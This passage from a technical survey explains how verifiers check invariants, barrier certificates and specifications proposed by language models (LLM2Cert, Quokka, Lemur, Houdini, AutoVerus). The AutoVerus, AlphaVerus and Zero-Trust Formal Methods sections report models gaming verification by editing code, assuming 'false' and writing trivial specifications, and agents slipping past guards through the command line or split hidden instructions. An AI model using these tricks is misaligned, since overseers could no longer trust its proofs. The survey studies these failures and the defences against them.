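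LIFT's checker confirms or refutes each proposed bound, and after a failure the model gets specific feedback and tries again. LIFT proved termination for 152 of 171 programs. When Li, Hu and colleagues reran it with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and their own time limits, it proved termination for 140 of 170 programs from the same collection. Their own tool, RAINFALL, has the model write ranking functions directly, and it succeeded on 161 of those 170 programs and 333 of 358 in all. According to Li, Hu and colleagues, the LIFT researchers had argued that small errors spoil ranking functions too easily to make them worth requesting from a model. RAINFALL's results count against that view, at least when the model sees its errors and can try again.

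### Why a trajectory cannot cross a barrier

When a system moves continuously, differential equations give its velocity in every state, and a trajectory is the path it follows from its starting state. There is no next state, so the induction over steps no longer works. A barrier certificate B replaces it. This is a smooth function of the state that, in the version used by Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, meets three conditions:

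- B ≥ 0 at every initial state.
- B < 0 at every unsafe state.
- Wherever B = 0, B is rising along the flow, at a rate greater than 0.

One can compute the rate in the last condition, called the Lie derivative, without solving the equations. It is the sum, over all variables, of the slope of B in that variable's direction times the speed of the system in that direction. Some papers, such as *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020), state the rule with all the signs reversed.

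Suppose a trajectory led from an initial state to an unsafe one. B would be at least 0 at the start and negative at the end. Because B is continuous, it would equal 0 for a last time and be negative after that. But B is rising at that moment, so it must be positive immediately afterwards. This is a contradiction, so no such trajectory exists.

As with ranking functions, a small weakening of the rule makes it unsound. Suppose a point starts at x = 1 and moves left along a line at speed 1, and every x ≤ −1 is unsafe. The point reaches an unsafe state after two seconds. The candidate B = x³ is positive at the start and negative at the unsafe states. It is 0 only at x = 0, where the curve is flat, so its rate of change there is also 0. If the rule required only a rate of at least 0 there, the verifier would accept this candidate and declare the system safe.

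### A barrier proposed by a language model

Cao and colleagues' system, LLM2Cert, has a language model propose the certificate and, where the system has controls, a way of steering it. In their running example the state is a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂, with two control inputs, u₀ and u₁:

dx₁/dt = x₂ + u₀

dx₂/dt = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₁

The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must stay out of a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). Each control input must lie between −1 and 1. The model proposes the control inputs u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²) and u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²), and the barrier B = 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is 0 on the circle of radius 1 around the origin. That leaves four obligations to prove.

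| Obligation | Why it is true | What proved it |
|---|---|---|
| Both control inputs stay between −1 and 1 | x/(1 + x²) always lies between −1/2 and 1/2 | The solver cvc5 |
| B ≥ 0 at the initial states | x₁² + x₂² is at most 0.36 there | The solver Z3 |
| B < 0 at the unsafe states | They all lie more than 1.8 from the origin | The solver Z3 |
| B is rising wherever B = 0 | Its rate of change is at least 3/10 | A proof in Lean |

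The cosine makes the last obligation hard for solvers. Z3 and Yices do not support cosines. dReal does, but it needs a stated range for each variable, and here the domain is the whole plane. The remaining solver, cvc5, reached its 30-second time limit. LLM2Cert then passed the obligation to a language model that writes proofs for Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The model could write only the proof, not the statement. Its first two attempts failed on technical errors, and Lean accepted the third.

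The accepted proof is short enough to follow by hand. Working out the rate of change of B gives

dB/dt = 2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + q·x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂², where q = −1.4 + 0.2x₁².

On the circle, x₁² + x₂² = 1, so neither square exceeds 1. The first term is therefore at least x₁² and the second at least x₂², so their sum is at least 1. The product x₁x₂ lies between −1/2 and 1/2, and q lies between −1.4 and −1.2, so the third term is at least −0.7. The last term is never negative because a cosine is never below −1, which is the only property of the cosine the proof uses. The total is therefore at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

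### What dReal's answers mean

No algorithm can always decide whether a formula containing functions such as sine and cosine has a solution over the real numbers. dReal avoids this problem by allowing a small tolerance δ (unrelated to the δ of ranking functions), a method from *Delta-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (2012). It answers either "unsat", with its usual meaning, or "δ-sat", which means that a version of the formula loosened by δ has a solution.

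Suppose the obligation is that x² + 0.0001 is positive for every x between −1 and 1. The solver looks for an x with x² + 0.0001 ≤ 0, and there is none. With δ = 0.001, the loosened condition is x² + 0.0001 ≤ 0.001, which x = 0 satisfies. dReal may then correctly return either "unsat" or "δ-sat". *Probabilistic bounded reachability for hybrid systems with continuous nondeterministic and probabilistic parameters* (2014) calls a "δ-sat" answer in such a case a false alarm. A δ below 0.0001 would prevent it here. But if the obligation is x² ≥ 0, which holds with equality at x = 0, "δ-sat" remains a permitted answer however small δ is.

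So "unsat" proves the obligation, and "δ-sat" neither proves nor refutes it. The 2012 paper argues that "δ-sat" is still informative about whether a system can reach a bad state, because a system that a tiny disturbance would make unsafe is hardly safe in practice. That argument is reasonable for questions about the system, but not for questions about a candidate. Dividing B by 1,000 in the example above leaves the system unchanged and gives an equally good barrier, but it shrinks the guaranteed rate of change on the circle from 0.3 to 0.0003. With a tolerance of 0.001 and stated ranges for the variables, dReal could then answer "δ-sat" for the new barrier.

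LLM2Cert treats "δ-sat" like a timeout and sends the unchanged obligation to Lean. This happened to eight obligations in the certificates it eventually verified, and Lean proved all eight.

### LLM2Cert's results

Cao and colleagues tested LLM2Cert on 105 problems. Some concern safety and others stability, meaning that the system stays near a resting point or returns to it. The certificate for stability is a Lyapunov function, which is lowest at the resting point and never rises as the system moves. The language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had up to five attempts at each problem. A quick test on sampled states rejected plainly wrong candidates, and the solvers and Lean checked the rest. The model received any counterexample or failed proof before its next attempt.

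LLM2Cert verified 81 of the 105. To measure what each kind of checker contributed, the researchers then tested solvers and Lean separately on those 81 certificates. The solvers, given up to 15 minutes per obligation, verified 59 and left 22 unresolved, all for systems with non-polynomial equations. Lean verified 64. All 81 certificates were correct, so the lower counts reflect only what each checker could prove in the time allowed.

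Cao and colleagues describe the soundness of their system as having two layers. The conditions must imply the property, and the candidate must meet the conditions. They proved the implication in Lean, which is needed only once for each type of problem and guards against mistakes like the one that lets x³ through. The second layer must be checked for every candidate. Of the 296 obligations behind the 81 certificates, 253 rely on a solver's "unsat" result and 43 on a Lean proof. Both layers concern the equations, which a real vehicle or machine may not follow exactly.

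They also ran five earlier tools on the problems those tools support, 51 in all. The tools verified 19 by their own standards, some of which are looser than the theorems require. For instance, some accept "δ-sat" or leave out a small region around the resting point. When the researchers rechecked the 19 certificates against the exact conditions, 11 passed, four failed, and four came back as "δ-sat", so those last four may still be correct.

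## Using a candidate before it is proved

Proving an invariant can take a verifier a long time, and that time is wasted if the invariant is too weak to prove the claim. Many tools therefore first assume a candidate, check whether the claim would follow from it, and prove the candidate separately. This is safe only if the tool combines the two answers correctly.

### What an assumption does to a program

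To take a candidate for granted, a tool inserts an assume statement into the program. As Wu and colleagues define it, an execution that reaches the statement continues unchanged if the candidate is true at that moment and ends there if it is false. An assert statement marks a claim for the verifier to check. An execution violates the claim if it reaches the assert statement while the claim is false, but ending at an assume statement is not a violation.

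Suppose a tool inserts the false candidate x mod 4 = 1 as an assumption at the top of the small loop, just before the check that x is not 30. On the first arrival x is 0, so the assumption fails and the execution ends before the check. The verifier correctly reports that no execution of the modified program violates the claim. It would report the same for "x is never 32", which is false of the original program, and even for "x is never 0". All three claims are vacuously true of the modified program because no execution reaches the check.

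A false assumption can also affect the analysis later in an execution. If the tool assumes that x is below 20, the loop runs normally through 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16 and then stops at 20. The claim "x is never 32" again appears to hold, because the assumption excludes the part of the execution that refutes it.

### Two queries and three rules

Quokka sends the verifier two queries about each candidate:

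1. Is the candidate true in every execution of the original program?
2. Is the claim true in every execution of the program with the candidate inserted as an assumption?

Wei and colleagues give three rules for combining the verifier's answers:

- If the second answer is "refuted", Quokka reports the claim as refuted, whatever the first answer is.
- If the first answer is "proved" and the second is not "refuted", Quokka reports the second answer.
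- In every other case, Quokka reports "unknown".

The table applies these rules to the small loop, supposing that the verifier manages to settle both queries.

| Claim | Candidate | Is the candidate true? | Is the claim true under the assumption? | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x is never 30 | x mod 4 = 0 | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| x is never 30 | x mod 4 = 1 | Refuted | Proved | Unknown |
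| x is never 32 | x is below 20 | Refuted | Proved | Unknown |
| x is never 32 | x is below 1,000 | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted |

Wei and colleagues' proof that Quokka is sound relies on the verifier's answers being sound and on two facts about assumptions. First, every execution of the modified program is also an execution of the original, possibly cut short. Second, if the candidate is true in every execution of the original program, the two programs have the same executions.

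Suppose Quokka reports the claim as proved. Only the second rule allows this, so the verifier must have proved the candidate and also proved the claim under the assumption. Since the candidate is true in every execution, the original and modified programs have the same executions. The claim is true in every execution of the modified program, so it is also true in every execution of the original.

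If Quokka reports the claim as refuted, the verifier has proved that some execution of the modified program violates the claim. That execution is also the beginning of an execution of the original program, so the original violates the claim too. This half of the proof does not depend on whether the candidate is true. In the last row of the table, the candidate "x is below 1,000" is false, but the loop still reaches 32 before the assumption stops it.

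Quokka can run both queries at the same time because a refutation under the assumption is final immediately, while a proof under the assumption counts only once the candidate is proved.

The rule for refutations does need a verifier that never raises false alarms. Suppose the claim "x is never 30" and the candidate "x is even" are both true. A simple checker that looks at one step at a time finds the state x = 26, which is even and leads to 30, but which the program never reaches. If the checker reported this as a refutation, Quokka would declare a true claim false. A sound verifier would return "unknown" if 26 was all it had found, but many checkers do not distinguish "unknown" from a refutation. In the lecture *Invariant Generation Using Houdini*, Donaldson has the tool report that a program "may be" incorrect and warns that the report can be a false alarm. Quokka could use a checker of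 that kind for proofs but not for refutations.

A candidate that merely repeats the claim cannot cause a false verdict either, but it doesn't help the verifier. The second query is trivial, because any statement implies itself, and the first is as hard as the original problem. Wei and colleagues found that language models often propose such candidates.

### Lemur's chain of goals

Quokka gives up on a candidate that the verifier cannot prove. Lemur may instead request a second candidate to help prove the first, then a third to help prove the second. It keeps a list of goals that starts with the original claim, works on the last goal, and holds at most one assumption at a time. Wu and colleagues give eight rules for moving from one state to the next.

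| Rule | When it applies | What Lemur does |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | The verifier cannot settle the current goal | Takes a candidate from the language model as its assumption |
| Repair 1 | The verifier cannot settle the current goal even under the assumption | Gets a revised assumption from the model |
| Decide | The verifier proves the current goal under the assumption | Drops the assumption and makes it the new current goal |
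| Repair 2 | The verifier refutes the current goal, which came from the model | Returns to the goal before it, with a revised assumption |
| Backtrack | The verifier fails to prove the current goal, which came from the model | Returns to the goal before it, with a different assumption |
| Success 1 | The verifier proves the current goal without any assumption | Reports the original claim as proved |
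| Success 2 | The current goal, which came from the model, is "stable", and the goal before it also follows from its negation | Reports the original claim as proved |
| Fail | The verifier refutes the original claim, with or without an assumption | Reports the original claim as refuted |

In the small loop, suppose the model first proposes x mod 4 = 1. The verifier proves that x is never 30 under this assumption, for the vacuous reason given above, so Decide turns the candidate into a goal. The verifier now has to prove it without help and refutes it at x = 0. Backtrack returns Lemur to the original claim, and the model proposes x mod 4 = 0. Decide makes that the current goal, the verifier proves it, and Success 1 ends the search. The true candidate "x is even" would not have become a goal, although the false one did, because it doesn't help the verifier prove the claim. Repair 1 would have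 sent it back to the model.

Lemur's "proved" verdict is sound because every goal on the list implies the original claim. This is true at the start, when the claim is the only goal. The Decide rule adds a goal only after the verifier has proved that it implies the previous one, so the new goal also implies the original claim. The other rules leave the list unchanged or shorten it. So when the verifier proves the last goal outright, the original claim follows.

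A "refuted" verdict needs more care, because refuting a candidate does not refute the original claim. Refuting x mod 4 = 1 shows that the model guessed wrong, but it does not settle the claim about 30. The Fail rule therefore applies only to the original claim. Like Quokka's first rule, it permits an assumption because assumptions can end executions early but cannot add new ones.

Four of the eight rules (Propose, the two repairs and Backtrack) call the language model, and none of these four can end the search with a verdict. The rules allow a search to run forever, so Wu and colleagues add limits to prevent this.

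### Making use of a false candidate

Success 2 lets Lemur build a proof on a candidate that is not an invariant. Consider a program that reads an integer k once and then runs a loop. A variable x starts at 0, and each iteration adds k to x if k is at least 0 and subtracts k otherwise. The claim is that x is never negative. The candidate "k is at least 0" is not an invariant, because it is false in some executions. The claim holds whether the candidate is true or false, because x never decreases when the loop adds a k that is at least 0 or subtracts a negative k.

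This argument works because k never changes, so each execution falls entirely into one of the two cases. Wu and colleagues call a candidate stable if, within any single execution, it is either true every time execution reaches its place in the program or false every time. Success 2 is sound for stable candidates because, if the candidate is always true in an execution, the assumption that it is true cuts nothing from that execution, so the claim holds. If the candidate is always false, the same reasoning applies to its negation.

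Without stability, a split into two cases can prove a false claim. In the small loop, x mod 8 alternates between 0 and 4, so the candidate x mod 8 ≠ 4 is true on the first arrival at the top of the loop, false on the second, and so on. The claim that x is never 32 is false. But execution stops at x = 4 if the candidate is assumed and at x = 0 if its negation is assumed, so neither modified program reaches 32, and the verifier would correctly prove the claim in both cases. Neither case includes any execution of the original program that runs for more than one iteration.

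A tool that uses this rule must therefore establish stability, and a mistake in that check would be as serious as a mistake in the verifier. A simple sufficient test is whether the candidate mentions only variables that the program sets before the loop and never changes again.

### Relaxing instead of assuming

An assumption is dangerous because it removes executions. In *Correctness Witness Validation by Abstract Interpretation*, Saan, Schwarz and colleagues (2023) introduce an operation with the opposite effect, called "unassume". They designed it to let one verifier check invariants recorded by another without trusting the verifier that recorded them. The method applies to abstract interpreters, which are verifiers that compute, for each point in a program, a description covering every state that can occur there. The description may be as simple as a range for each variable.

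In their first example, x starts at 40 and a loop subtracts 1 until x is 0. The analyser starts with the range [40, 40] and extends it to [39, 40] after one iteration. It then drops the lower limit to avoid reducing it by 1 at a time, and cannot recover it afterwards. Its final result is only that x is at most 40.

Now suppose the analyser receives the candidate "x is between 0 and 40". The unassume operation expands the initial range of 40 to 40 into 0 to 40. The loop body runs only when x is not 0, so one iteration turns this range into 0 to 39. Because that result lies within 0 to 40, the range no longer needs to grow, and the analyser has confirmed an invariant it could not find alone.

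The wrong candidate "x is between 10 and 40" would stretch the range to 10–40. The next iteration reaches 9, so the analyser has to extend the range again and is likely to lose the lower limit as before. The result is less precise, but it still covers every state the program can reach. Saan and colleagues require only that unassume never drops a state the description already covered. The analyser can then use a candidate to help prove a claim even if it never proves the candidate itself. *Validating Concurrent Correctness Witnesses with Ghosts by Thread-Modular Abstract Interpretation* (2026) uses unassume for programs with several threads, where it preserves soundness for the same reason.

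### Many candidates at once

Language models often return several candidates together, some of them wrong, and the correct ones may be provable only in combination. With n candidates there are 2ⁿ subsets, too many to try one by one. Loopy, the tool by Kamath and colleagues, first checks each of the model's answers as a whole. If none works, it pools the candidates from all of them and uses Houdini's method to look for a subset that works.

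Houdini checks all the candidates together, deletes those that fail, and repeats the check on the rest until none fails. In each round, the verifier checks that every remaining candidate is true when execution first reaches the loop. It then gives the variables arbitrary values, assumes that all the remaining candidates are true of them, runs the loop body once, and checks that every candidate is still true.

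Donaldson works through a program with seven candidate invariants. The variables x, y and z start at 1, 2 and 3, and a counter i starts at 0. While i is below 10,000, each iteration moves y's value into x, z's into y and x's old value into z, and adds 1 to i.

| Candidate | True in every execution? | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| i ≠ 0 | No | Deleted in round 1 | i starts at 0 |
| i > 0 | No | Deleted in round 1 | i starts at 0 |
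| i = 0 | No | Deleted in round 2 | One iteration makes i equal to 1 |
| x ≠ y | Yes | Deleted in round 2 | No candidate says that y and z differ |
| i < 10,000 | No | Deleted in round 3 | 9,999 leads to 10,000 |
| i ≥ 0 | Yes | Survives | Adding 1 keeps i at 0 or more |
| i ≤ 10,000 | Yes | Survives | The body runs only when i is below 10,000 |

No state satisfies both of the candidates i = 0 and i ≠ 0, so in the first round all seven candidates pass the test of the loop body vacuously, and only the test on entry rejects any. If the tool stopped there and kept the five candidates that passed both tests, it would accept the false statement i = 0. Houdini has to check the remaining candidates again after every deletion, since any of them may have passed only because the check assumed a candidate that has since been deleted.

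Only the last round counts as a proof. In that round, every surviving candidate is true on entry and remains true after one iteration from any state in which all the survivors are true. These are the entry and preservation conditions for the conjunction of the survivors, so the conjunction is an inductive invariant. As Kamath and colleagues note, this guarantee holds however the tool chose which candidates to delete. A tool that deleted candidates at random could miss a proof, but any set that passed the final check would still be inductive.

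Donaldson argues that Houdini's deletions leave the largest inductive subset of the candidates. If two sets are each inductive, so is their union, so a single largest set exists. Its members all pass the check when the tool assumes exactly that set, and they still pass when it assumes more candidates, because extra assumptions can only rule out counterexamples. Houdini therefore never deletes a member, as long as the solver answers every query. Each round deletes at least one candidate or ends the search, so n candidates need at most about n rounds.

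Houdini cannot add candidates that the proposer left out. The true candidate x ≠ y fails because the verifier cannot rule out y = z, which would make x and y equal after the next iteration. If the proposer had also supplied y ≠ z and z ≠ x, all three would have survived, because each iteration only rearranges the three inequalities. Houdini also does not combine candidates with "or".

### Guesses that no check can refute

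Flanagan and Leino designed the original Houdini to guess some contradictions. For every method in a Java program, it proposes the precondition "false", meaning that the method is never called. Any call that the program might make refutes this guess, so if the guess survives, the method is dead code.

Flanagan and Leino made an exception for the method in which the program starts. No code inside the program normally calls it, so nothing would refute the guess "false" there. ESC/Java would then treat that method's body as unreachable, along with every call in it, and "false" could survive for the whole program. The checker would find no errors because it would have assumed that the program never runs. To prevent this, they required every candidate to hold in the program's initial state, which is the entry condition again.

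Library methods raised a similar problem because Houdini often had no source code for them. If it guessed that a library method's result was both below 0 and at least 0, it could not refute either guess by checking the method. ESC/Java would then conclude that the method never returns and would skip all the code after the call. Houdini therefore made only consistent guesses about library results, such as that a number is at least 0 or a reference is not null. These guesses were still unproved and sometimes wrong, but Flanagan and Leino accepted this in a bug-finding tool because more cautious guesses produced too many false alarms.

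### When candidates may support each other

Houdini's survivors can depend on one another without circularity because each relies on the others only at the previous iteration. Suppose that two candidates are both true at the start, and that any step from a state in which both are true leaves both true. If either ever became false, there would be a first moment at which this happened. That moment could not be the start, and both candidates were true just before it, so the step would have kept both true. Bradley uses the same reasoning to let a search assume the claim itself while it looks for supporting invariants. He calls this "seemingly circular reasoning", and it is sound once the claim and the supporting invariants together form an inductive invariant.

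The reasoning fails if each candidate relies on the other at the same moment. In the small loop, consider the two false statements "x is below 32" and "x is never 32". If a tool assumes either one at the top of the loop and checks the other immediately afterwards, the execution stops when x reaches 32, so the check never fails. The tool can therefore derive each false statement from the other. In the extreme case, a tool that assumes the candidate "false" can immediately prove it. Checking whether the statements are preserved from one iteration to the next exposes the error, because both are true when x is 28 and false after the next step. Lemur instead avoids the circularity by requiring a successful chain to end either with a goal that the verifier proves without any assumption or with a split into two cases on a stable candidate.

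Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) study this problem for systems of several processes, where a proof about each process may assume that the others behave correctly. They describe such mutual dependence as a known source of unsoundness, and derive a circular rule that they prove sound and complete.

Even when the assumptions concern only earlier moments, a tool may rely on the results only if every candidate passes. *Efficient Verification of Multi-Property Designs (The Benefit of Wrong Assumptions)* (Goldberg, Güdemann and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to check several properties of a circuit by proving each one on the assumption that all the others held at every earlier moment. If all of them pass, all are true. If any could be violated, any property that failed earliest would also fail its own check, because every assumption would have been true until then.

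If only some candidates pass, those may still be false. In an example by Goldberg and colleagues, a counter is supposed to return to 0 after reaching 128, but a bug lets it do so only when an input called req is on. Two properties are checked, that req is always on and that the counter never exceeds 128, and both are false. The first fails because nothing controls the input. The second passes because its check assumes the first, and the counter works correctly as long as req is on. Goldberg and colleagues use this pattern to find faults. The properties that fail are the ones that can break first, so an engineer should look at them before the others. Here the failure points to the circuit's handling of req. The check is also quick, whereas refuting the second property directly requires following the counter up to 128.

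The solver's answers are correct in all of these examples, even those that lead to false conclusions. The second property of the counter does follow from the first, and the claim about 32 does hold in both halves of the invalid case split. A tool that reported either claim as proved would be unsound even with a perfect solver, because the error would be in the code that combines the answers. The soundness theorem therefore has to cover the whole procedure, from the first assumption to the final verdict, as the theorems for Quokka and Lemur do.

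## The specification and what the proposer may write

The soundness theorem assumes that the proposer cannot change the program or the claim. In practice, a language model returns text, which a tool inserts into a formula, a proof, or the program's source code. In some of these places, the text can change the program or the claim being verified.

### Five kinds of output

The table lists what a proposer might write, from the least risky to the most.

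| The proposer writes | What "proved" guarantees | What someone else must make sure of |
|---|---|---|
| A predicate with no side effects | The original claim about the original program | That the text really has no side effects |
| The body of a proof, under a fixed statement | The fixed statement | That the proof has no gaps and adds no axioms |
| Annotations in the source code | The claim as it stands in the annotated program | That the code and the claim are still the original ones, with no unproved assumptions |
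| The code | That the new code meets the fixed specification | That the specification requires enough |
| The specification | That the code meets whatever the specification states | That the specification expresses what people want |

The theorem is true in every row, but it applies only to the system and claim the verifier receives, and the proposer controls more of both further down the table.

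### An assignment in place of a comparison

Invariants belong in the first row, but one can end up in a lower row if a tool pastes it into a program as text. In C, "x == 4" tests whether x is 4, while "x = 4" sets x to 4 and has the value 4, which C treats as true, like every number except 0.

Suppose a model proposes "x = 4" as an invariant for the small loop, and the claim to be proved is that x is never 32, which is false. Quokka's first query inserts the text at the top of the loop as an assertion. Each time execution reaches it, the assertion sets x to 4 and passes, because 4 counts as true. The second query inserts the same text as an assumption, which also sets x to 4, so x is never 32 when execution reaches the check. The verifier correctly returns "proved" for both queries, and Quokka's rules then treat the false claim as proved. The text "x = 30" can cause the opposite error. It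 sets x to 30 immediately before the check that x is not 30, so the verifier would refute the true claim that x is never 30.

The proof that Quokka is sound assumes that inserting a candidate can only end executions early. Wei and colleagues therefore filter each candidate before it reaches the verifier. The filter rejects any text containing ++, --, a compound assignment such as +=, or a single equals sign, but allows comparisons and ordinary arithmetic. The model's answer must also follow a set format and name one of the permitted places in the program. The prompt includes an instruction not to modify any variable, but the model may not follow it, so soundness depends on the filter.

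A list of forbidden symbols may be incomplete. If a program contains a function that resets a global variable, a call to that function changes the state without using any symbol on Quokka's list. A C parser would also accept the call, since it is valid C. A list of permitted symbols is safer. LLM2Cert takes expressions in a small language of declared variables and supported functions, parses each one into a tree before building any obligations from it, and never makes the model's text part of a program.

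The filter belongs to the trusted base, the set of components whose errors could make a false property pass. The filter is much smaller than a verifier, but a gap in it can have the same effect.

### A fixed statement and a free proof

LLM2Cert uses Lean proofs where solvers fail. The tool writes the definitions, hypotheses and theorem statement, and the language model writes only the proof body and any helper lemmas. The model can write anything there, because Lean checks every step against the fixed statement.

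Lean offers two ways to finish a proof without proving the claim. One is "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof that lets people work on the rest first. The other is to declare a new axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, so a model could declare as an axiom the obligation it was supposed to prove. Cao and colleagues therefore check each finished proof and reject it if it contains a placeholder or depends on any axiom beyond Lean's standard ones.

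The definitions must be fixed as well as the statement, so that the model cannot edit either. One obligation for a barrier certificate B is that B is negative at every unsafe state. If the model could redefine the set of unsafe states as empty, any function would satisfy this obligation, and Lean would accept the proof because it would be valid under the new definition.

### Annotations in source code

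Verus verifies Rust programs. Programmers write the specification, the loop invariants and other hints in the same file as the code. Tools that use a language model with Verus commonly send the model the whole file and get a whole file back, so the model can change anything in it, including the specification.

*AutoVerus* (Yang et al., 2024) reports that it was hard to stop models from changing the code they were supposed to prove correct. In one example, a loop over an array a sets a total to 0 on the first pass and adds a[i] on each later pass. GPT-4 tended to move the reset in front of the loop and add a[i] on every pass. This version is tidier, but its total includes the first element of the array, which the original leaves out.

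AutoVerus treats a returned program as unsafe if it changes the code or the specification. A companion tool, Lynette, strips out the annotations and checks that the remaining code matches the original. It also compares the preconditions and postconditions, and searches for statements that make Verus accept something without proof. In the main experiment, Lynette rejected 326 of the 2,637 proof candidates produced by language models (12.4%). That figure includes harmless rewrites as well as harmful ones, so it does not measure how often a false claim would have passed. With the filter in place, AutoVerus proved 137 of 150 tasks.

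*AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) gives the model even more freedom. The system translates programs from Dafny, an older verification language, into Verus, so the model writes the code, the annotations and the specification. Translations that pass become examples in later prompts, so the system improves from round to round without any change to the model's weights. When the researchers removed the stage that filters out bad translations and ran the system on 100 programs, the model at first assumed "false", which makes any proof succeed, in a single program. That program then served as an example, and soon the model was assuming "false" in every program. Using a verifier's verdict as a training signal encourages the same behaviour.

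Even after that statement was blocked, the model wrote trivial specifications and used a rare debugging option that permits infinite loops. The second trick works because, as Hoare pointed out, a loop that never finishes satisfies any postcondition.

The soundness theorem still holds in this case. An assumption of "false" removes every execution that reaches it, so "proved" was the correct result for the program Verus received. The model had changed Step, and the theorem held for the changed system. The mistake was to treat a result about the returned file as a result about the original program. A stricter interface would have prevented this mistake, but better invariants would not.

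A proposer that can run commands on the verifier's computer is harder to confine. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), Tobias Philipp describes building a system in which AI agents write verified software under specifications they are not allowed to edit, then testing its guards by planting violations. Two of three edits to a protected specification got through because the guard monitored the file-editing tools but not the command line. Two of four hidden instructions to skip a proof also got through. One was in a file type the scanner did not read, and the other was split across two lines.

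Philipp fixed these gaps, and the guards then stopped every planted violation. But the guards still run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent could write to a protected file by a route that no guard checks. Enforcing the rules from outside the agents' account would be a stronger remedy, which Philipp leaves to future work.

### Specifications that require too little

A specification can be inadequate even if nobody has tampered with it. One of Aggarwal and colleagues' examples is a function that removes duplicates from a sorted list of numbers. Its specification makes three demands on the result:

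- The numbers are in strictly increasing order.
- Every number in the result occurs in the input.
- Every number in the input occurs in the result.

Without the first requirement, a function could return its input unchanged. Without the second, it could add numbers that were not in the input, and without the third, it could return an empty list. In each case, the verifier would correctly report that the function meets its specification.

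A precondition can also be too strong. The duplicate remover needs a sorted input, so its precondition might be that for all positions i and j with i ≤ j, the number at i is at most the number at j. If the writer puts "less than" instead of "at most", only the empty list satisfies the precondition, because when i and j are the same position, the number there would have to be less than itself. The verifier will then accept almost any code that handles the empty list correctly.

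If the precondition rules out the empty list too, no input satisfies it, and every claim about the function is vacuously true. In the theorem's terms, the system has no initial states, so even the candidate "false" passes the entry condition. A solver can detect this if someone runs it to find an input that satisfies the precondition. In the "less than" example, it would return the empty list, and a person would have to notice that this is suspicious. Requiring the input to have at least two numbers would expose the mistake.

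Researchers have automated some of this checking. AlphaVerus prompts a language model with only the specification to write the simplest program that meets it, such as one that returns an empty array. If Verus accepts that program, AlphaVerus discards the specification. Because Verus is sound, an accepted trivial program proves that the specification is too weak, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is strong enough. *Automated Proof Generation for Rust Code via Self-Evolution* (2024) describes another test that alters existing test cases to make them wrong and checks whether the specification rejects them. For the duplicate remover, the input 1, 1, 2 should give 1, 2. If the test case is changed to give only 1, the third demand rejects it.

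Whether a specification is too weak depends on the user. One of Philipp's protected specifications is for a proof checker, a program that reads a solver's proof that a formula has no solution and either accepts or rejects it. The specification requires only that the formula has no solution whenever the checker accepts a proof. A checker that rejects every proof would meet this requirement. So would one that works normally until a secret trigger makes it reject valid proofs, or one that copies its input to an outsider. Philipp did not build such checkers, but the wording of the requirement permits them.

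This is enough for someone who worries only about false claims, but not for someone who depends on the checker to keep working or to keep its input secret. For those needs, Philipp suggests requiring a theorem that the checker accepts every valid proof, or a separate argument that it leaks nothing. In the system as built, only 14 worked examples and a set of benchmarks test whether the checker accepts valid proofs.

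Deliberately changing verified code gives some idea of how much its specification leaves open. Philipp made small automatic changes to the proof checkers and some example programs, producing 492 altered versions that still compiled. Verification rejected 396 of them. Of the 96 that passed, 32 only made a checker reject more proofs, and 19 altered example functions whose postcondition was missing or too weak to exclude the change.

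### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same separation for AI systems that act in the world. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In the theorem's terms, the world model supplies Init and Step, and the specification supplies Bad. The guarantee can be a proof that covers every case or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

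Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a prominent critic of the proposal, objects that the difficulty lies in the first two components. Nora Ammann, one of the paper's authors, answers such criticisms in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Replying in the comments, Hatfield-Dodds calls the idea of specifying and verifying non-trivial safety properties "risible". He adds that advocates point to well-understood, closed domains when they argue the approach is feasible, but to current or near-future AI when they argue it is needed. Another commenter asks how anyone would model human psychology soundly, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it.

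Ammann answers that the world model need only be a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. For example, a model that only bounds a temperature below 50 can be correct without predicting the temperature. The theorem supports this answer because, if every real step is also a step in the model, every real step preserves any invariant that all the model's steps preserve.

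Suppose nobody knows how much each iteration of the small loop adds to x, only that it is some multiple of 4. A model that allows every multiple of 4 is sound, and "x mod 4 = 0" still proves that x is never 30. A model that allows every even number is also sound, but x can reach 30 in it, so no invariant can prove the claim. If the real loop occasionally adds 1, neither model covers it, and a proof based on either guarantees nothing about the loop. The dispute is therefore about whether anyone can build models of complicated surroundings that include everything that can really happen but still rule out enough to prove useful claims.

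Ammann also recommends monitoring the system while it runs, and switching to a trusted backup if observations don't match the model. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That goes too far, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and monitoring checks whether it is.

The other reply to the objection is that people can read and dispute a world model and a specification much more easily than the internal workings of a large neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues say that society should ideally decide which risks are acceptable through collective deliberation. Philipp's project gives an idea of how much labour this could save. The specifications for human review, including their translations for Verus, come to about 5,000 lines, while the agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle (a language for machine-checked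 proofs) and Rust.

But those specifications are for proof checkers, where mathematics settles what a correct answer is. Even there, reviewers can miss mistakes, such as the misplaced parenthesis Philipp found in the published standard for SMT solvers. Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the paper, describes a more promising case for AI safety in a comment on Ammann's article. He proposes a gatekeeper for machines that make DNA, which would allow only sequences on a list approved by, for example, a biosafety board. The rule is short enough for anyone to review, although the board could still approve a dangerous sequence. No such list exists for harm in general. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to define formally, and suggest using several specifications at once where no single one is adequate.

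## From program to formulas

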